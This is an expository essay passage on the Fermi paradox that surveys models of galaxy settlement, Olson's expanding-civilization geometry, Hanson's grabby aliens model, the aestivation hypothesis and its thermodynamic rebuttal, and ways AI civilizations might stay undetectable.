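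Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2021) simulated a deliberately pessimistic case in *The Dynamics of the Transition from Kardashev Type II to Type III*. According to Centauri Dreams, the ships travel at about 10 kilometres per second, comparable to the Voyager probes, and reach only ten light years. Each system launches at most one ship every 100,000 years, and its technology dies out after 100 million years. The settled region still spreads widely within the simulated billion years. It grows slowly at first, speeds up near the centre, where stars are close together, and stalls in the sparse outskirts, which makes the centres of galaxies good places to search. *The Search for Technosignatures* adds that the massive black holes there could supply energy, and that some civilizations might gather around them instead of spreading out.

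If filling a galaxy is this easy, the absence of aliens here needs an explanation. Newman and Sagan argued in 1981 that no civilization has had time to fill the Galaxy, because long-lived ones must grow slowly and fast-growing ones die young. Jason Wright, who co-wrote both simulation studies, told Quanta Magazine that this argument confuses the survival of individual settlements with the survival of the species.

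Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues offer a different answer, in which settlers fill the Galaxy but individual settlements keep dying. The share of suitable systems that are occupied at any time then settles at

X = 1 − T_l / T_s

where T_l is the average time between launches and T_s is the lifetime of a settlement. If settlements last a million years and launch every half a million, half of the suitable systems are empty. With 3% of systems suitable and lifetimes of a million years, a system has roughly a one in ten chance of going a million years without a visit. In another run, where the survivors huddled in a few clusters, the chance was 89%. Earlier visits might have left no trace. A settlement that lasted 10,000 years on Earth four billion years ago would almost certainly be undetectable today.

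This is a good answer to the claim that an unvisited Earth proves an empty Galaxy. It seems weaker for AI, because it works only if settlements are short-lived compared with the time between launches. Settlements of machines that can repair and copy themselves might last much longer, and then nearly every suitable system would be occupied.

### Fermi bubbles

A galaxy that settlers had only partly converted might have a hole in it. Carrigan (2010), in *Starry Messages*, considered a civilization that builds a Dyson sphere around each star as it spreads. The region would grow dark in visible light and bright in the infrared, although all its stars would still be there. Carrigan named it a "Fermi bubble", after Fermi's supposed remark that patient travellers could cross a galaxy in a few million years. (Astronomers use the same name for two unrelated lobes of gamma-ray emission above and below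 the Milky Way's centre.)

In a rough check of the Whirlpool galaxy, M51, which faces us from about 30 million light years away, Carrigan found no unexplained gap larger than about 5% of the galaxy's area, equivalent to a circle some 20,000 light years across. Smaller bubbles could easily go unnoticed because the dark lanes between spiral arms already look like gaps. In some spirals, the arms are so patchy that even a large bubble would look natural. Elliptical galaxies have much less structure, so the astronomer James Annis suggested searching those instead.

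Timing is a more serious problem. A front moving at a tenth of the speed of light crosses a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in a million years. If every galaxy went through this once, at a random moment in the last ten billion years, only about one in 10,000 would be partway through at any time, and the rest would be untouched or finished.

Slower expansion lasts longer, but the settled region disperses. At a thousandth of the speed of light, crossing the Galaxy takes 100 million years, about half the time the Sun takes to orbit it. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, Wright, Mullan and colleagues compare slow settlement to the mixing of a gas. Each settled star drifts in its own direction, and the galaxy's rotation stretches the settled region. The result would look more like a modest covering fraction across much of the galaxy than a bubble. Searches for sharp dark regions would therefore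 mainly detect fast expansion, and only during a short phase.

### How much warning an expansion would give

Between galaxies the distances are much greater, and the travel time of light matters more. Suppose that an expansion begins D light years away and moves at a fraction b of the speed of light. Light from its beginning reaches us after D years. The front itself arrives after D/b years. The expansion is therefore visible for

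D/b − D = D(1/b − 1) years

before it gets here. For a distance of a billion light years, this is a billion years if b = 0.5 but only about ten million if b = 0.99. In the faster case, astronomers would see the front apparently cross a billion light years in ten million years, because it follows so closely behind its own light. The expansion of the universe makes these times somewhat longer. The formula also gives only the longest possible warning, since the first converted galaxy has to be conspicuous enough for somebody to notice.

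The physicist S. Jay Olson has built a series of models that apply this geometry to the whole universe. In a 2015 model, which *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) summarizes and simplifies, expanding civilizations appear at random places at a rate f(t), and each then grows as a sphere. The share of space that is still free at time t is

g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t, t′) dt′)

where V(t, t′) is the volume that a front started at time t′ has covered by time t. Physicists developed this kind of formula for bubbles of a new phase of matter growing in the early universe. The integral is the average number of fronts that would have reached a given point, and the exponential is the chance that none has.

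Some useful numbers follow if all fronts move at the same speed. Take all the places from which light emitted at some past moment could have reached us by now. They fill a ball around us. The places from which a front could also have reached us fill a smaller ball, with b times the radius and so b³ times the volume. If b is 0.99, then 97% of the civilizations that began early enough and close enough for us to see would already be here. The chance that an observer in free space sees nobody also follows from Olson's formula, and equals g raised to the power 1/b³ − 1. The last column gives it for a universe that is already half full:

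| Speed of the front (b) | Warning from 1 billion light years | Share of visible starts whose fronts would already be here (b³) | Chance of seeing nobody when half of space is occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 billion years | 0.1% | almost zero |
| 0.5 | 1 billion years | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 250 million years | 51% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 110 million years | 73% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 10 million years | 97% | 98% |

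We can only look at the sky from a place that no expansion front has reached. When fronts are fast, observers in such places almost always see no expanding civilizations. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers who can report on them. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, calls the result an "extragalactic Fermi paradox", in which no civilization is visible beyond the Milky Way even though civilizations fill a substantial part of the universe.

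The table includes the speeds of Armstrong and Sandberg's three rockets. An empty sky is strong evidence that expansion is rare if fission rockets are the best that any civilization can build, but it is hardly any evidence if antimatter rockets are practical. Better technology, perhaps designed by AI, would make an expansion harder to see.

*Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson 2015) concludes that a visible expansion should appear at cosmological distances, as a cluster of converted galaxies whose boundary moves at a moderate fraction of the speed of light. A single converted galaxy nearby, surrounded by untouched ones, would be unexpected, so surveys of nearby galaxies are not ideal for finding this kind of civilization.

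Assuming a single expansion speed is a simplification, and Olson's general framework allows several. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) defends the assumption by arguing that the travel time between galaxies is much longer than any other delay, and that ambitious civilizations will all run into much the same practical limit on their spacecraft. The paper also argues that restraint is unstable because it requires everyone to agree not to expand, while launching one fast, self-replicating craft is enough to start an expansion.

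### The grabby aliens model

In Olson's models somebody has to supply the rate at which expanding civilizations appear. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to estimate it from the history of the Earth and from humanity's place in cosmic time. They call their expansionist civilizations "grabby". All of these expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and last until another one displaces them. The paper does not mention AI, and the model works the same way for machines. It has three parameters:

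1. The power n describes how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilization rises with time.
2. A time constant sets how common they are.
3. The expansion speed is a fraction of the speed of light.

The power comes from the "hard steps" model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Suppose that life has to pass n steps in order, and that each would typically take much longer than the planet lasts. The chance of completing any one of them is then roughly proportional to the time available, and the chance of completing all n within time T is proportional to

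Tⁿ

With six hard steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance of completing them all. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

In the model, the hard steps on the rare planets that succeed are equally spaced on average, however much they differ in difficulty, and the time left over at the end has the same average length. Earth has about 5.4 billion habitable years in total, so each interval should average 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests n ≈ 3.9. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests n ≈ 12.5. Two intervals from one planet are weak evidence. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible, and they also make adjustments for applying the law to whole galaxies.

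With a power this high, humanity looks early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of around 2,000. If their planets stay habitable, nearly all advanced life should arise on them in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1% of civilizations would have appeared by now in almost every version of the calculation. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, at most 10.6% would have appeared by now for n = 6.

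The proposed explanation for why we look early is that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty space for new ones to appear in. If so, we look early only when we count a long future in which civilizations like ours could not arise.

Hanson and colleagues then use our date to estimate the time constant. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our place and time are typical of those where grabby civilizations begin. Finally, they estimate the expansion speed from the empty sky. At a typical starting date, a third to a half of the universe is already occupied, and any occupied region we could see would usually look much larger than the full Moon. We see none, so speeds below about a third of light speed are very unlikely, and they conclude that the true speed is over half of light speed.

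With these three values the model gives the following estimates:

- Grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the volume of the universe.
- Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies that the paper uses, which includes small ones, such territories are roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years across.
- Our descendants, if they expand, would meet another civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

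The slower scenarios fit less well with the empty sky we observe. At half the speed of light and n = 6, more than three quarters of grabby civilizations could already see another one when they began to expand, so we would have to be among the minority that could not. At three quarters of light speed and n = 12, an empty sky is much less unusual, and half of the simulated civilizations would meet a neighbor in 190 to 880 million years.

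Hanson and colleagues also estimate how common quiet civilizations are. Suppose that each grabby civilization starts out as a quiet one like ours, and that only a fraction p of quiet ones become grabby. The smaller p is, the more quiet civilizations there must be for each grabby one. With n = 6, p would have to be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilization has ever existed in our Galaxy. For us to expect one to be active now, assuming a lifetime of a million years, p would have to be below one in ten million. They point out that people who hope to find neighbors should therefore be pessimistic about humanity's chances of expanding, and that people who hope humanity will expand should be pessimistic about finding neighbors.

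### Disputes about the grabby aliens model

The argument from earliness depends on the reference class, the group from which we treat ourselves as a random draw. In a universe where nobody ever expands and new civilizations keep appearing for trillions of years, some still appear 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. At least as many appear at that date as in a universe where expansion sets a deadline, because no neighbor has taken their planets. If we ask only how many civilizations are in our position, our date therefore doesn't support the deadline. It does so only if we reason as though we could have been any civilization in the history of the universe, because without a deadline so many would appear later that a date as early as ours would be unlikely.

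Philosophers do not agree on how to settle this. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to theories with more observers, which cancels the penalty for having so many late ones. Olson adopts it in a 2020 paper, while Hanson and colleagues mention it only as a reason to expect more quiet civilizations for each grabby one. The earliness argument therefore seems the least secure part of the model. The selection effect of fast expansion does not depend on that argument, and would hide grabby civilizations even if our date were unremarkable.

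How well the model fits our situation also depends on whether we count civilizations or individuals. If a grabby civilization contained vast numbers of people or machine minds, a random individual would almost certainly live inside one, and the fact that we don't would count against the model. Hanson and colleagues count each civilization once, at its start, and only if it can see that it is outside everybody else's territory. That is reasonable for working out what observers like us should see, but it doesn't explain why we are such observers.

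Some readers object that humanity may never become grabby, so the date when we appeared cannot be used to estimate when grabby civilizations begin. The paper responds with an analogy: someone who can tell how high they could jump on an unfamiliar planet has learned something about its gravity, even if they never jump. This reply works if civilizations that become grabby usually do so soon after reaching our level, but not if they must first pass through another long series of hard steps.

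Our early appearance may also have a less dramatic explanation. Planets around small, long-lived stars may be poor places for life, since many always keep the same side to the star and are exposed to violent flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that this would explain our earliness only if nearly all such planets were unsuitable, including ocean worlds, where most of these problems matter little. Still, if there were only one or two hard steps and habitable planets did not last much longer than ours, our earliness would need little explanation.

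Critics also question whether expansion would be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that industry run by AI could spread between the stars with only a weak signature. If so, the absence of a visible frontier is poor evidence that nothing is expanding, although the model could still limit how densely such civilizations are spaced. Hanson and colleagues had argued that heavy use of resources usually changes how a place looks, but they admit that this is only a tendency. If the change is subtle but we would still notice being inside an occupied region, their estimates of timing would still hold, but their estimate of speed would not, so expansion could be slow. Astronomers could then search the sky for faint circular borders between different kinds of space.

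If we could be inside the region the machines occupy and not notice, the model no longer applies. Quiet machines could still explain our early date if they stopped new civilizations from appearing. But Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes would only need to stop other civilizations from launching probes. Until it tried to launch its own, a civilization like ours could appear at any date and see an empty sky.

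## Waiting for a colder universe: the aestivation hypothesis

A civilization that had stationed such guards among the stars might then do little else for a very long time. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that the oldest civilizations expanded long ago, took control of the matter they wanted, and then went dormant. They call this aestivation, after the dormancy of some animals during hot summers. The universe is still hot compared with how it will be in a trillion years, and energy saved now would power far more computation once it has cooled.

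Sandberg had outlined the plan in a 2010 blog post, which *The current era is the only chance of setting up game rules* summarizes. The plan has three ages: expansion, when self-replicating probes claim as much matter as they can; preservation, when nobody uses much of it; and harvest. If aliens have already reached the preservation age, they may own most of the universe without showing it.

The sleepers in the 2017 paper could well be machines, although the paper is not about AI transitions. It assumes that more resources help with almost any final goal, an idea drawn partly from Nick Bostrom's work on the motives of artificial agents. It also assumes that computation is a fair measure of what resources can achieve. A civilization that wanted happy minds would need computation to run them, and one that wanted knowledge would need it to think. The argument therefore applies equally to the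 original civilization and to an AI that had replaced it.

### Why energy would buy more computation later

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so at half the temperature the same energy can erase twice as many bits. Even reversible computers have to erase some bits to correct errors and clear memory for reuse.

Refrigerating the processors saves nothing overall, so the paper takes the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, now 2.7 K, as the one that matters. The expansion of space stretches this radiation and cools it. Because the expansion is accelerating, the cooling will become exponential:

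T(t) = T₀ e^(−Ht)

where T₀ is the present temperature and H is the long-run rate of expansion. The temperature will then halve about every 12 billion years.

The background temperature will not fall forever. An accelerating universe has a horizon, a distance beyond which nothing can ever reach us, and theory predicts that this horizon gives off faint radiation at a fixed temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The background will cool to that level after its temperature has halved about a hundred times, which by the paper's estimate will be 1.4 trillion years from now. Without this minimum temperature, a rational sleeping civilization would never wake up, because it would always gain by waiting longer.

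Dividing today's temperature by the floor gives the paper's headline estimate that each joule could eventually power 10³⁰ times as much computation as it does now. At that rate, converting the Earth's entire mass into energy in the far future would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe would today.

The wait need not feel long, because minds that run as software could pause themselves and experience the reward as immediate. They would still need to be confident of surviving the wait, so, according to the paper, probably only civilizations that have already dealt with the dangers of their own technology would try it.

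### How much of the gain is within reach

The factor of 10³⁰ is an upper limit, because any civilization that uses energy warms itself above its surroundings. The temperature of a sphere of fixed size rises with the fourth root of the power it uses, so the number of bits that a fixed store of energy can erase scales as P^(−1/4), where P is the power. Using the energy 10,000 times more slowly allows ten times as much computation.

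Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković work through the case of a civilization that spans a supercluster of galaxies, about 160 million light years in radius, and uses all its ordinary matter as fuel. Burning that fuel at today's temperature would pay for about 10⁸⁵ erasures. The last column compares the later options with this:

| Pace of the harvest | Power | Temperature | Erasures | Gain over today |
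|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish within 10³³ years | 6 × 10²¹ W, like a dim red dwarf | 8 × 10⁻⁶ K | 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| Run at the coldest temperature that still helps the hardware | 10¹⁰ W, like a large power plant | 10⁻⁸ K | 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| Run near the floor | about 10⁻⁷⁵ W | about 10⁻³⁰ K | 10¹¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |

(The paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures for the first case, but its own figures for power, time and temperature work out to 10⁹⁰.)

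The paper treats the middle case as more realistic. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, most memory errors would come from quantum tunnelling, which cooling does not reduce. The background will be that cold in about 270 billion years. The harvest would then take more than 10⁴⁴ years, so it would also require protons to last that long, and nobody knows whether they do. Near the temperature floor, the civilization would have to pause for a hundred quadrillion years after each erasure while the heat escaped.

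Landauer's formula may also give the wrong minimum energy for erasing a bit at such temperatures, because it assumes that the surroundings are large enough to absorb heat without changing. A review, *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2015), reports that erasure generally takes more energy with a finite heat bath. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) adds that the formula becomes uninformative as the temperature approaches zero, and that physicists have derived a stricter bound. At 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, thermal radiation peaks at a wavelength of about 100 billion light years, several times the distance to the horizon, so it hardly resembles an infinite bath. A gain by a factor of several hundred million is much easier to believe than one of 10³⁰, though it would still be a strong reason to wait.

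### Six assumptions

A reason to wait does not by itself explain an empty sky. For that, the paper needs six assumptions:

1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can expand over large volumes and control what is there.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some mature civilizations choose to aestivate.
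6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

The first two follow from the ages of planets and how few resources intergalactic settlement takes, and if either is wrong, Fermi's question has a different answer. The gain in computation supports the fifth. The hypothesis depends mostly on the other three, and the paper acknowledges that coordination and defence are hard to judge.

A single faction that woke early could build Dyson swarms that everyone could see. The sleepers have a reason to prevent this, because anyone who starts early uses up fuel they are saving. They could leave machines behind to stop their own impatient members, invaders and newcomers. The hypothesis therefore avoids the usual weakness of explanations that require all aliens to behave alike, as long as one such civilization controls the region we can see.

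A commenter on the LessWrong post that announced *That is not dead which can eternal lie* finds this inconsistent, and asks why sleepers who can let the stars burn would care whether somebody else uses the starlight. They would probably care because starlight is only a tiny part of what they own, and a newcomer that dismantled planets and sent out probes would be taking the rest.

Defence is less certain, and the hypothesis fails if territory cannot be defended. Guards already have whole solar systems of material in place, while attackers have to bring theirs across interstellar space. But an attacker can call in help from an area that grows with the square of the time available, so the outcome depends on how many resources transport uses up. According to the paper, two mature civilizations that met would probably be evenly matched, and each could perhaps deter the other by threatening to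 destroy its own resources before losing them. The threat would not work against an enemy that wanted those resources destroyed.

The guards must also have let humanity appear, so they cannot have sterilized every habitable planet, though that would be the simplest policy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest a ban on launching self-replicating probes instead. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, we might not notice the local outpost until we broke its rules, and it might then destroy us.

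Such outposts could be extremely hard to see. Garrett points out that even a dormant civilization needs equipment running now for monitoring, maintenance and computing, and argues that searches for cold waste heat are therefore worthwhile whether or not civilizations are dormant. This is true in principle, but existing observations of nearby stars can detect waste heat only down to roughly 10²⁰ watts. A guard post that ran on a few gigawatts would be tens of billions of times too faint.

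### Losses that a sleeper should prevent

The guards may be undetectable, but their work should not be. A civilization that is saving matter and energy for later has a reason to stop the universe from wasting them in the meantime. The hypothesis therefore predicts that astronomers should find wasteful processes strongly damped. The test is whether prevention costs less than the loss. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković go through the main candidates:

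| Process | What is lost | What prevention might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Stars shining | About 0.07% of a star's mass over its lifetime | Dyson swarms, or stars put out |
| Massive stars collapsing into black holes | About 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars | Few hot blue stars and few bursts of star formation |
| Winds blowing gas out of galaxies | Under 4% of the outflow from a large galaxy | Quiet galactic centres and few bursts of star formation |
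| Galaxies colliding | Gas, stars and dark matter thrown into intergalactic space | Galaxies steering around each other |
| The expansion of the universe | Nearly all matter outside the home cluster | Galaxies hauled together |
| Stars drifting out of galaxies | Most stars, over 10¹⁹ years | Nothing, because the harvest starts long before |

The paper argues that the energy lost as starlight hardly matters, though it seems the most obvious waste. Nuclear fusion releases so little of a star's mass that a sleeper who can convert matter into energy by other means, such as black holes, still has more than 99.9% of the fuel left when the star dies. If starlight were a serious loss, sleepers would have enclosed the stars or shut them down, and according to the paper, observations clearly show that nobody has done so on a large scale.

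This is less convincing by the paper's own test. Over its lifetime, a star like the Sun radiates energy equivalent to about 1.35 × 10²⁷ kilograms of mass, roughly 4,000 times the mass of Mercury. Building Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, which could collect a good part of that energy, would use up one Mercury. Storing the energy for a trillion years would be difficult, but the paper suggests beaming it into a black hole and extracting it later. Unless storage takes far more resources than that, a patient civilization should want the starlight, and its swarms would be visible while they collected it.

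Preventing black holes would be less conspicuous. Stars that begin with more than about 25 times the Sun's mass tend to end as black holes, and a little extra dust makes a collapsing gas cloud cool faster and break up into smaller stars. A galaxy that forms about one solar mass of stars a year would need only about three Earth masses of dust a year. The seeding would be invisible from far away, but the absence of massive blue stars would be noticeable. Our own Galaxy has such stars, including Eta Carinae, which has around a hundred times the Sun's mass.

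Holding back galactic winds is less promising. The authors consider enclosing the Milky Way in a graphene balloon. The balloon would have a mass of 1.8 million Suns, and getting enough carbon for it would require processing about 400 million solar masses of stars or gas. Since it would save only about ten times its own mass in gas, they conclude that it isn't worth building.

Preventing galaxies from colliding would take engineering on a much larger scale. Two galaxies would have to change their relative speed by 200 to 300 kilometres a second to miss each other. The paper estimates that a galaxy would turn 3.5% of its mass into energy to do this, and would shine as brightly as 500 trillion Suns if the manoeuvre took a billion years. The 3.5% looks too high, because a rocket that used light as its exhaust would need only about 0.1%, but even then the galaxy would be hundreds of times brighter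 than the Milky Way. Astronomers see many galaxy collisions but have not seen a galaxy manoeuvre to avoid one.

The correction also affects which civilizations would steer to avoid the collision. More than 95% of the galaxy's mass is dark matter. At the paper's figure, a civilization that could use only ordinary matter as fuel would have to burn nearly all of it to save the rest of the galaxy, so it would accept the collision. At the corrected figure of 0.1%, it would burn only a few percent of its ordinary matter. More kinds of sleeper might therefore have a reason to steer, and the absence of steering is evidence against more of them.

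The expansion of the universe causes by far the largest loss. In about 100 billion years, it will have carried everything outside our small group of galaxies out of reach. A civilization that began hauling matter inward early enough could, in the best case, collect 2,700 times the mass of its home supercluster, or perhaps a hundredth of that if gas and dark matter could not power the move. The effort would emit very conspicuous radiation. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion about civilizations that are not aestivating. They could build Dyson spheres around stars of 0.2 to 1 solar masses and use the starlight to propel the stars home from up to several tens of megaparsecs away (a megaparsec is 3.3 million light years). This might increase their future energy supply several thousandfold.

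A civilization could save resources without moving them, however. Loeb (2018), in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, objects that the smaller stars are too weak to cover such distances in time, and proposes that a civilization could instead migrate to a rich cluster of galaxies, which gravity will hold together anyway. It could then move from star to star within the cluster for up to ten trillion years. Astronomers on Earth probably couldn't see its journey.

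Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković conclude that observations count against sleepers that value dark matter as fuel and those that want to keep as much matter as possible in one connected region. Any sleepers near us either care only about their own galaxy or supercluster, or have spread widely without minding that the expansion of the universe will cut their colonies off from one another. They recommend looking for galaxies that lose unusually little matter and for clusters more massive than standard cosmology predicts. They base their conclusion on the absence of anything conspicuous and do not calculate an upper limit.

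Some supporters think even this is too generous. The LessWrong post announcing *That is not dead which can eternal lie* accepts the physics but calls the conclusions "likely wrong", because sleepers would still want to gather stray stars and cosmic dust. In another post, *Hidden universal expansion*, one of the paper's authors says the main problem is explaining why the sleepers would be hidden. Automated systems could do the gathering while everyone slept.

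### The reply from Bennett, Hanson and Riedel

In 2019 the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, together with Hanson, challenged the reason for sleeping. Bennett helped found the physics of computation and developed much of the theory of reversible computers. The three argue that the scarce resource is negentropy rather than energy. Negentropy is the difference between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have. Erasing one bit uses up one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the sky.

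To find where the original argument goes wrong, they built a simple model of it with four parts:

- a memory that starts blank and gradually fills with errors
- a store of energy that can do a great deal of work but cannot absorb any entropy
- an infinite heat bath, representing the cosmic background, that cools over time
- a machine that uses work from the store to move entropy from the memory into the bath

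In this model, waiting saves energy because the entropy can only go into the heat bath, which cools over time. Putting N bits there takes NkT ln 2 of work, where T is the bath's temperature.

The second part is the unrealistic one, because real matter can absorb entropy as well as supply energy. Suppose a civilization has one kilogram of water at 350 K and another at 280 K. A heat engine running between them can power the eraser, which deposits the unwanted entropy in the cooler water. This can continue until both are at 315 K, by which time they have absorbed about 5 × 10²⁴ bits. The background temperature does not appear in the calculation, so the civilization can erase the same number of bits today or in a trillion years, although waiting requires it to keep the two kilograms apart.

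Hot stars still shine into cold space, and most matter is far from equilibrium. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has no incentive to wait before it has taken control of all the matter it can reach, stopped that matter from losing entropy or heat in uncontrolled ways, and used it until everything is at the same temperature. We are nowhere near that point.

Once a civilization does get there, the original argument revives. All its matter is now at one temperature T_R, and the only difference left to exploit is the one between that matter and the cooling sky. If the sky is at temperature T, the number of bits the civilization can erase is

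N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

where C is the heat capacity of the matter. When the sky is very cold, this grows in proportion to 1/T. A "patient" civilization that waits for the lowest temperature gets the full benefit. A "greedy" one that uses each small difference as soon as it appears gets almost nothing beyond its first round, because a temperature gap half as large yields only a quarter as many erasures.

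Even then, the civilization could put off going to sleep. It could build an insulated container around some of the background radiation, run an engine between the container and its own matter until their temperatures were equal, and then build another. Each container requires more matter, so a cooling universe gives the civilization another reason to seize all the matter it can reach, including cold matter that seems useless.

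Like the original paper, the reply by Bennett and colleagues treats the background as an infinite heat bath. They acknowledge that a finite number of photons might undermine both arguments. They also ignore the limits of insulation and the growing difficulty of exchanging heat with an ever thinner background.

Hanson's blog post about the reply, *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, adds that the entropy a computer produces at each step is roughly inversely proportional to the time allowed for the step. A civilization trying to limit entropy would therefore compute slowly, which is a reason to start as early as possible. It would also have to stay active enough to notice an attack and respond.

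Black holes offer another way to avoid waiting, which Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković themselves mention in a footnote. The larger a black hole is, the colder its horizon. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K, tens of quadrillions of times colder than the background today. A civilization that could use it to absorb heat would already have a sink much colder than the 10⁻⁸ K at which cooling stops helping the hardware. Nobody has shown how to build such a system, but that is also true of most of the machines in this debate.

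### What survives of the hypothesis

Sandberg and colleagues do not seem to have published a formal answer. Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized the argument fairly, but this does not mean he accepted their criticism. He had also allowed for an exception of this kind in Universe Today's *Maybe the Aliens Aren't Hiding, they're Sleeping*, where he advises waiting "unless there is some magical energy source or entropy sink". Bennett and colleagues in effect argue that the sink exists and is ordinary matter.

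In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), Sandberg explains that a computer with blank memory can swap an unwanted bit for a known zero without spending energy, but that the memory eventually fills up and the bits must then be released as heat. Bennett and colleagues would agree, so the dispute is about how much blank memory the universe still has, and they seem to be right about that. The gain from computing in the far future may be real, but a civilization can be active now without losing it if it keeps its entropy in matter it controls.

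An ordinary Dyson swarm radiates its waste heat into open space, where the entropy can't be recovered, so a civilization that followed the reply's advice would avoid that design. It might be active and still give off little heat, at least until its reservoirs filled. But stars also radiate heat into space at an enormous rate. A civilization that wanted the most computation over the whole future would try to stop them or capture their light, whether it was dormant or active, and the stars around us appear to be burning freely.

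Dormant civilizations with limited wants fit the observed sky best. If waiting makes energy hundreds of millions of times more valuable, one solar system might be enough for everything they ever planned to do, and they could leave the Galaxy's other stars burning. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković think that civilizations that stay home like this could be common. But a civilization that needs only one solar system has little reason to police the others, so nothing prevents a less patient neighbor from spreading visibly across the Galaxy.

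## Other ways an AI civilization could stay quiet

Aestivation is one of several proposals in which advanced civilizations exist but are hard to detect. In the others, they shrink into dense computers, move somewhere cold, collapse, stop growing, or spread using machines too small to notice. All of these proposals have to account for the possibility that a neighboring civilization expands visibly instead of staying quiet.

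Suppose that N civilizations have been able to expand visibly, and that each had an independent chance q of doing so. The chance that none did is

(1 − q)^N

If the Galaxy has 100,000 civilizations, as Corbet estimates, q must be below about seven in a million for silence to be at least as likely as not. With five, q could be as high as 13%. Each faction also adds another chance of an exception, and there has been plenty of time for exceptions. Centauri Dreams' *New Uses for the Eschaton* (2025) cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver's point that most of the Galaxy's Earth-like worlds are about two billion years older than ours.

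This objection may not apply if someone enforces quiet, as the guards in the aestivation hypothesis would, or if a physical limit prevents every civilization from expanding. An incentive to stay quiet is weaker than a limit because it only affects civilizations that want what it offers. If there have been very few civilizations, all of them may have stayed quiet by chance, but then their rarity explains most of the silence.

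### Dense computers and black holes

Advanced civilizations may turn into something we wouldn't recognize. Ćirković's review *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) calls this the transcendence hypothesis and treats the futurist John Smart's version as a variation. In *The transcension hypothesis* (Smart, 2012), civilizations make their computers ever smaller, denser and more efficient, until they end up in something like a black hole. Smart considers this a developmental process, like the growth of an embryo, and according to the paper's subtitle, advanced civilizations "invariably" leave our universe. *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021) more cautiously describes transcension as something that may await advanced intelligence everywhere.

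The speed of light gives a physical reason for staying compact. According to Centauri Dreams, the physicist Frank Wilczek argues that the parts of a fast-thinking mind have to be close together to exchange up-to-date information. Light travels only 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a machine whose parts must all respond to one another that quickly can't be much larger than a shoebox. But this limits only the size of a single mind, not how many minds a civilization might build or how many stars it might use to power them.

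Smart predicts that radio leakage from young civilizations will stop as they approach transcension. He also predicts fewer planets with signs of life in the inner part of the Galaxy's habitable region, where the oldest civilizations would have arisen. His weakest assumption is that nearly every civilization transcends. He compares those that stay in ordinary space to failures of development, which are rare in living things. But embryos develop reliably because natural selection has removed the lineages in which they did not, and there is no evidence that civilizations have gone through similar selection.

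A civilization that computed with black holes might not be quiet. Dvali and Osmanov (2023) argue in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations* that nothing else can store as much quantum information in a given space. A black hole of about one kilogram, roughly the mass of a human brain, would have a million times the brain's memory, and its contents could be read in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

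A black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, and the time needed to read it grows with the cube. If the builders divide the same mass equally among ten black holes instead of putting it all in one, they have a tenth of the memory but can read it in a thousandth of the time. By the same rule, reading a black hole with the mass of the Sun would take more than 10⁶⁰ years. Dvali and Osmanov therefore expect civilizations to make large numbers of microscopic black holes.

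Quantum theory predicts that small black holes are hot and give off Hawking radiation, which includes every kind of particle. Computers made from such black holes would therefore emit ordinary photons and neutrinos, even if their builders were made of unknown particles that affect ours only through gravity.

Dvali and Osmanov estimate how many such civilizations there would have to be for IceCube, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole, to detect them at energies of around 40 trillion electronvolts. They give two ranges, 2,500 to 42,000 and 2 million to 140 million. Presumably, IceCube's sensitivity sets the lower end of each range, and the number of neutrinos it has already recorded sets the upper end.

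By the standard formulas, a black hole that radiates at these energies has a mass of roughly a thousand tonnes at most and evaporates within about a second. Its builders would have to keep replacing it, and each replacement would take up to 10²³ joules. The Sun's whole output could power a few thousand replacements a second. The builders might catch most of the radiation and reuse its energy, but that energy would eventually leave as ordinary waste heat, and the neutrinos would escape through any shield.

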